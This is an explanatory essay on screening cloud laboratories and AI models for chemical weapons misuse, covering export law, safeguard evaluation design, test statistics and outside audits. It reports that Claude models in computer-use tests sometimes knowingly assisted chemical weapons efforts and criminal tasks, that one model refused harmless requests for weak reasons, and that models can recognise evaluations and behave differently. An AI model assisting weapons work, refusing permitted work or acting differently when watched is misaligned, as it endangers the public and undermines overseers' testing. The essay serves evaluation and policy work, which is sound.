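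Job screening examines the experiment itself, which gives the provider better evidence than a chemical seller, who sees a quantity and an address. Because the provider receives detailed, machine-readable instructions, software can match the requested materials and expected product to control lists before a robot starts work. A chemist can then ask about jobs that don't fit the customer's stated project. At least some providers have introduced screening, but Brockmann and colleagues found few warning signs to look for beyond listed chemicals and agents, particularly when a customer is developing something new.

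Screening one job at a time could miss a project split over several jobs, so a cloud laboratory could also use a stateful monitor. The laboratory's records would probably be easier to interpret than a chat history, since they show which materials the equipment used and what it produced.

An automated laboratory records every action and all the data it generates. The provider can use these logs to check that the experiment that ran was the one it approved, and to account for its materials. If 100 units of A entered a job, the procedure used 60 and 30 went back into storage (invented figures), someone should find out what happened to the other 10. The most likely explanation is a spill or a mistyped number, but a provider that never compares the figures could also miss a theft.

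After a suspected violation, investigators can use the logs as evidence of what happened, although not necessarily of why. According to Brockmann and colleagues, many states require proof of intent to convict someone of breaking export controls, and intent may be hard to establish from a series of automated steps. Evidence that a provider helped a customer avoid screening would show intent more clearly. They add that a provider the authorities have briefed can't later claim it didn't know its obligations.

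DNA suppliers offer a precedent for common standards. Several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members now supply up to 80% of the world's commercial gene-length DNA. They follow a shared protocol for screening orders, checking customers and confirming the end use. A major cloud laboratory provider and several automated biology facilities belong to the consortium. A chemical equivalent would need different lists and expertise. But the market for cloud laboratories is small enough for a few companies to set a standard, and a shared standard would reduce the fear of losing customers to a competitor that screens less strictly.

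### Whether export law reaches AI models

An AI model that a company runs on its own servers raises the same question as the cloud laboratory's design software, because the user gets access without receiving a copy. Brockmann and colleagues report that states interpret "export" differently, so some controls cover more of this access than others. The EU regulation's definition includes making controlled software and technology available electronically to people outside the EU, which seems to favour a broad interpretation. But even a broad interpretation covers only access to controlled items, and the Australia Group's lists do not name general software for running cloud laboratories. Some states might, however, control software that designs molecules.

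A model's answer is more likely to count as a technology transfer, since the user receives information and can keep it. The answer would still have to meet the definition of controlled technology, and much of what chat models tell people about chemistry is already public. It is unsettled whether the exemption for public information still applies when a model selects public facts, corrects errors in them and combines them into advice for one user's problem. That advice may not exist anywhere else, even if every fact in it is public.

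Technical assistance is another possible category. The EU's definition covers technical support for development, manufacture and testing, as well as "any other technical service". Brockmann and colleagues find that automated laboratory services do not fit the existing definitions easily, though help from a provider's staff might. By analogy, a company whose chemist advises a foreign customer may be giving technical assistance, but it is unclear whether the same is true of a company whose model produces the same advice. There seems to be little reason to treat the two cases differently if the aim is to prevent harm.

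Even if an answer needed a licence, licensing individual answers would be impractical. An authority reviews an application before a transfer, but the developer doesn't know in advance what the model will write. A government could instead license a whole service on condition that the developer blocks certain content and verifies certain users. The licence would depend on the classifiers and account checks that some developers already use, and the authority would need a way to judge how well they work.

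A catch-all control depends on what the developer knows, so it could apply without anyone making a decision about each answer. A classifier's flag alone would be weak evidence of knowledge, since most flags are false alarms. If a trained reviewer concluded that a foreign user was probably working on a weapon, the developer would find it much harder to claim ignorance. US law also restricts what US citizens and companies may do to support chemical weapons programmes abroad, even if no controlled item changes hands. Developers would do well to decide in advance when a reviewer must consult the company's export lawyers.

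Governments can also restrict a hosted service directly, including by nationality. In June 2026, a US order blocked foreign users from two Claude models. That order doesn't settle how ordinary licensing rules apply to a model's answer to a chemistry question.

Open weights are the hardest case for export law. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy and run it privately, so there is no buyer to check or destination to put on a licence. The exemption for public information may also apply, though lawyers could dispute whether it should protect a developer that makes a controlled item public without permission. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published weights. The department announced in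 May that it would rescind the rule. The rule defined capability mainly by the computing power used in training, so it would not have covered a small model specialised in chemistry anyway.

Any control on open weights would have to apply before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. This would turn an export rule into a review of what researchers may publish, which would hinder science much more than requiring a licence for a shipment. Such a review would be justified only if tests showed that a particular model provides serious uplift.

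Clearer guidance could resolve much of the uncertainty about hosted services without a new law. Brockmann and colleagues recommend that the EU continue its work on guidelines for intangible transfers and include examples that laboratories and software companies would recognise. They also want the Australia Group's enforcement experts to discuss how licensing applies to remotely accessed software. Where national interpretations still differ, a company with users in several countries has to ask each licensing authority separately.

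## Testing whether the screening works

A government that licensed an AI service on condition that it screens for weapons work would need to know whether the screening works. The developer's managers need to know too. Both can find out through a safeguard evaluation, a set of tests that measure how well protective measures prevent or detect misuse.

### Three questions that reports often merge

A developer can test whether a model contains dangerous information, whether it refuses to share that information, and whether the complete system stops or detects misuse. Each test requires a different version of the product.

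Testers measuring a model's capabilities need a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Anthropic trains "helpful-only" versions of its models for this. Testers measuring the model's own refusals need the released model with the separate filters switched off. To learn what a user can get, they need the product as sold, with its filters, account checks and monitors all running.

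Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests (all figures are invented). The helpful-only version answers 90 of them correctly. The released model refuses 70 of those and answers the other 20. The filters stop 18 of the 20 answers, so two reach the user, and a monitor later flags the account behind one of them. A report could truthfully give the share of requests answered as 90% for the helpful-only version, 20% for the released model before filtering, or 2% after filtering.

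The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process, with a capability assessment to determine whether a model needs protection and a separate assessment to test that protection. Merging the two can give misleading results. A high score on a chemistry test doesn't mean that users can get the answers. A low rate of harmful answers may only mean that the model doesn't know enough chemistry, in which case the apparent safety will disappear when the developer releases a more capable model.

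### An evaluator's procedure

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The list should cover filters, measures that keep people from accessing the system, and measures that maintain protection over time.

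An evaluator can begin by describing who might seek help with a chemical weapon, what training, money and time they have, and what they would have to obtain for the test to count as a failure. The description needs to be specific enough for testers to simulate, such as "a person with a science degree, one account and a month to spend" rather than "malicious users". AISI suggests turning each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards, so a rule against seeking help with a chemical weapon becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from getting it.

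Next, the evaluator keeps the content policy the same for the length of the test. If the developer changes the rules partway through, the same request may count as harmful before the change and allowed after it, and nobody can compare the two sets of results.

Chemists then build a harmful test set and a legitimate one. They should strictly limit access to the harmful set, since its contents are sensitive. The legitimate set needs as much expert work, because everyday questions about cleaning products won't show how the screen treats a toxicologist's requests. At least two experts should label each case independently, and the evaluator should report results for disputed cases separately. Both sets need complete account histories as well as single exchanges, or the test won't cover requests split into harmless-looking parts. The evaluator should also withhold part of each set from the developer,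 which could otherwise tune its classifier to the test.

The test has to cover every way of using the product: chat, the developer API, uploaded files, agents with tools, control of a computer, other languages, and any version with looser safeguards for verified users. Testers should also check that the safeguards are on in each. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for eleven months on exchanges with contractors, and no test of a classifier's accuracy would have revealed that.

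A fixed test set measures only the attempts that its writers thought of, so skilled testers also need time to learn from their failures and try again. The AISI post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a worked example of how to use the results of such tests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer trying to show that the large-scale harm expected from its assistant stays below a set level. For each tester, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled. It adjusts these curves for protections it has assessed separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates a trend from them.

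Suppose a tester needs 60 hours to get four answers. If the live service would have banned two accounts in that time, and each ban would have delayed a real user by 5 hours, the adjusted figure is 70 hours. The evaluator can compare this with the time available to the person in the threat description, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't allow. The comparison is valid only if the testers were about as skilled as that person. An extrapolated curve is also least reliable beyond the hours tested.

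The evaluator should measure the delay from the first harmful step to when someone acts. A monitor that raises a flag within two minutes doesn't help much if no reviewer looks at it for three days. The evaluator should also count false alarms per chemist as well as per exchange, for the reasons in the earlier example of a chemist who asks 50 questions a week.

The evaluator repeats the tests after each change. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives examples of changes that can call for retesting, such as a developer letting customers train the model further, or outsiders releasing new agent software or finding new ways around safeguards. A new threshold, a rewritten policy or a different fallback model is also a good reason to retest. Repeating the old test set shows whether the change broke something that used to work, but the evaluator also needs new cases because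 the developer and the testers learn from the old ones.

### Harmless stand-in tasks

When a tester gets past chemical safeguards, the developer is left with a harmful answer and a record of how the tester got it. Testers can avoid this by using a stand-in task, which is harmless but resembles the dangerous task in the respects the test depends on.

A developer can test its screening on a harmless subject by treating that subject as prohibited during the test. Staff write rules about the subject, train a classifier on them, and invite outsiders to try to get answers about it from the protected model. The testers don't need security clearance, the researchers can publish everything, and a leaked answer harms nobody. Researchers can measure uplift similarly by having volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without a model's help.

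A good result on H is evidence that the method can produce a robust classifier, but it doesn't show that the chemical classifier is robust. That classifier has different rules and training examples, and dangerous chemistry may be harder to separate from ordinary work. The test also provides little evidence about refusals, because training the model to refuse weapons requests shouldn't affect how it responds on a harmless subject. It also doesn't measure the burden on pesticide chemists, who may never ask about H.

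The resemblance is difficult to check because only people who understand the dangerous task can judge whether the harmless stand-in is equally hard, and they may be unable to explain their judgement publicly. If the stand-in is easier to look up or takes less practical skill, an uplift study based on it could overestimate or underestimate how much the AI helps with the dangerous task.

Stand-ins are therefore most useful for comparing designs and training testers. Before release, the developer still needs to run a smaller test with the real policy in a secure environment. Testers can limit what that test produces by recording only whether the screen would have let an answer through. When an expert must grade an answer, the evaluator can restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

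### The February 2026 computer-use finding

A test has to cover more than chat, as Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shows. The report, published on 10 February 2026, includes results from new tests in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, using windows and buttons as a person would. Both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, were more susceptible to misuse in these tests. In some instances they knowingly supported, "in small ways", efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

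The finding comes from a small pilot study that Anthropic describes in the model's system card. An AI model acting as an automated auditor played the user in an isolated computer environment. Some kinds of misuse appeared there that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in this setting, and that the gap was not new, since Opus 4.5 gave similar results. In its fuller account of one chemical case, the company describes the model's help as detailed, which is hard to reconcile with "small ways".

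The pilot was separate from the main scored tests, and Anthropic gave no failure rate, so the finding shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. The pilot also tested only the model's willingness to help. Because Anthropic excluded external safeguards, the result doesn't show whether a classifier would have stopped the answers or a monitor would have flagged the account.

The finding is easy to misread because the document is mainly about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes largely on its own. It explicitly excludes threats in which people's intentional misuse plays a central part, so Anthropic's risk rating of "very low but not negligible" applies to sabotage. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with the misuse finding and then reported the rating, though it noted that the assessment was mostly about models acting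 without malicious instructions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document from that month, gives the risk from known chemical and biological weapons the same rating, "very low but not negligible", and rates novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The rating for known weapons takes Anthropic's ASL-3 protections into account, including a search for widely available jailbreaks. For novel weapons, Anthropic relies on its judgement that the model isn't yet capable enough to help, and the only current safeguard it lists is continued monitoring of capabilities. Both ratings cover chemistry and biology together, across all modes of use, so they don't show how much risk Anthropic assigned to chemical misuse by an agent on a computer.

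### What later system cards report

Anthropic repeated the computer-use tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it released a week after the sabotage report. The model's card describes its behaviour as "noticeably more erratic" in this setting than in others. The model completed simple office tasks clearly connected to criminal enterprises, which it would have refused elsewhere. The card's examples do not include chemical weapons. The model also refused some harmless requests for weak reasons, so making it refuse more often overall would not have solved the problem. These tests were again small, and Anthropic did not include the extra safeguards it reserves for the most serious misuse.

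Later cards describe general improvement. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6, although it refused more harmless requests in one set of cyber-related coding tests. In July, Anthropic found "no new concerning alignment properties" in Claude Opus 5. That finding is relative to earlier models, so an old weakness could remain. A better overall score for misuse also doesn't show that the gap between computer use and chat has closed. To show that, a developer would have to run the same harmful and legitimate tasks in both modes and publish the results side by side.

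Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. AISI found that an early version of Opus 4.6 identified a single conversation as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that this awareness has a moderate effect on behaviour, mainly on the model's willingness to go along with harmful instructions. Refusal rates may therefore be somewhat higher in tests than in real use. Evaluators can reduce the problem by basing their scenarios on real work and by testing the filters separately, since a filter's score doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

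### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a screen and it blocks them all. If the screen's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives roughly this upper bound. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a single failure in the original 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

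The calculation covers only attempts like those tested. If all 300 were English questions typed into a chat window, the bound, however small, doesn't measure how well the screen works on an agent that controls a computer. The bound is also valid only if attempts are drawn at random from the same population as the test set, so it doesn't apply to a person who studies the screen and adapts.

Independence is just as important. If the testers wrote 10 requests and reworded each one 30 times, a screen that detects a request will probably detect most of its versions. In the worst case, the testers have effectively run only 10 tests, and the upper bound is about 26%. Anthropic based its main automated audit of Opus 4.6 on about 750 starting instructions, which led to around 100,000 queries. If the instructions are the independent units, even a perfect result would put the upper bound at 0.4%. Anthropic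 acknowledges that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures.

An average score can hide the failures that matter most. Anthropic illustrates this with two imaginary models. One gives detailed guidance on chemical weapons a quarter of the time, and the other always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. On a scale that combines frequency and severity, they could get similar middling scores. A chemical safeguard therefore needs its own result, with serious failures counted separately from minor ones.

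### What three layers add up to

Developers often defend an imperfect screen by saying that it is one of several layers. Suppose a request classifier, an answer classifier and an account monitor each miss 20% of harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, the share of harmful attempts that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000.

Suppose three screening layers each miss 200 of 1,000 misuse attempts. If their misses are independent, about 8 attempts (0.8%) get past all three. If all three miss the same cases, 200 get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. This could happen if the developer trained all three on examples from the same source, or if they all depend on recognising the same sign of misuse. Each layer's own miss rate is 20% in both situations, so an evaluator who tests the layers only one at a time can't tell whether the combined miss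 rate is 0.8% or 20%.

Even partial overlap in what the layers miss lets many more attempts through. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts are of a kind that every layer misses, and each layer also independently misses 100 of the other 900. Each layer still misses 20% overall, but about 101 attempts now get past all three. Nearly all of them are of the kind that every layer misses, so the developer would gain more from adding one layer that catches that kind than from slightly improving the existing three.

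Testers should run the same cases through every layer and record which ones each layer misses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards singly to locate weaknesses and together to see how the system will behave in use. The combined test should also include legitimate requests. If any layer can block a request and each wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, three layers together could block up to 3%.

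### Outside checks and legal duties

The developer usually runs these tests itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can run their own tests, review the developer's evidence, or enforce a legal duty to report it.

| Check | Whether it reaches chemical misuse | What stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing | Yes, as a stated priority | Methods and sensitive results |
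| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models | Yes, by name | Full reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for incidents above a set scale | Redacted passages and incident reports |
| Illinois's audit duty, from 2028 | Only if auditors examine chemical safeguards | Depends on what auditors must disclose |

AISI lists chemical and biological capabilities among its priorities for misuse testing. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, the institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publishes selected results, and doesn't intend its tests to certify safety. Some outside tests don't concern chemistry. AISI, for example, spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. The Opus 4.6 system card lists testing by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, among its biological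 results.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A similar review of chemical safeguards would be valuable because the reviewer could challenge an argument that the public sees only in part. The Norwegian research institute Simula works from published documents instead. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, without testing the models.

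The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models and treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four categories that signatories must assess. Signatories report their evaluations and safeguards to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, must involve independent outside evaluators. The public may get only a summary. Because the code groups these risks together, the AI Office would receive mostly biological results unless it asked specifically for chemical ones.

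California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Expert-level help with a chemical weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A poisoning that could kill ten people falls below that threshold. Sofi's complaint that such laws don't specifically address weapons evaluations is only partly right about California's law, which names chemical weapons but doesn't prescribe how to test models for that risk.

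SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, but Illinois will from 2028. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, they could approve one that ran a weak test for chemical weapons misuse exactly as planned. The audit would be more useful if auditors could choose some test cases and run them on the live system.

A company's voluntary reports may not contain everything it gives to regulators. Anthropic notes that its risk report isn't designed to meet every legal requirement, and that it handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. The company also removed an entire appendix from the public version. For the sabotage report, Anthropic gave the redacted text to an internal review team and planned to share it with some external reviewers. It planned to ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. This arrangement is reasonable when the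 evidence is dangerous, if at least some reviewers don't depend on the company for their income.

Much of the missing evidence would not be dangerous to publish, though. A developer could keep its harmful test cases secret and still disclose how many there were, how many were independent, who labelled them, when it last ran them, and which modes of use they covered.
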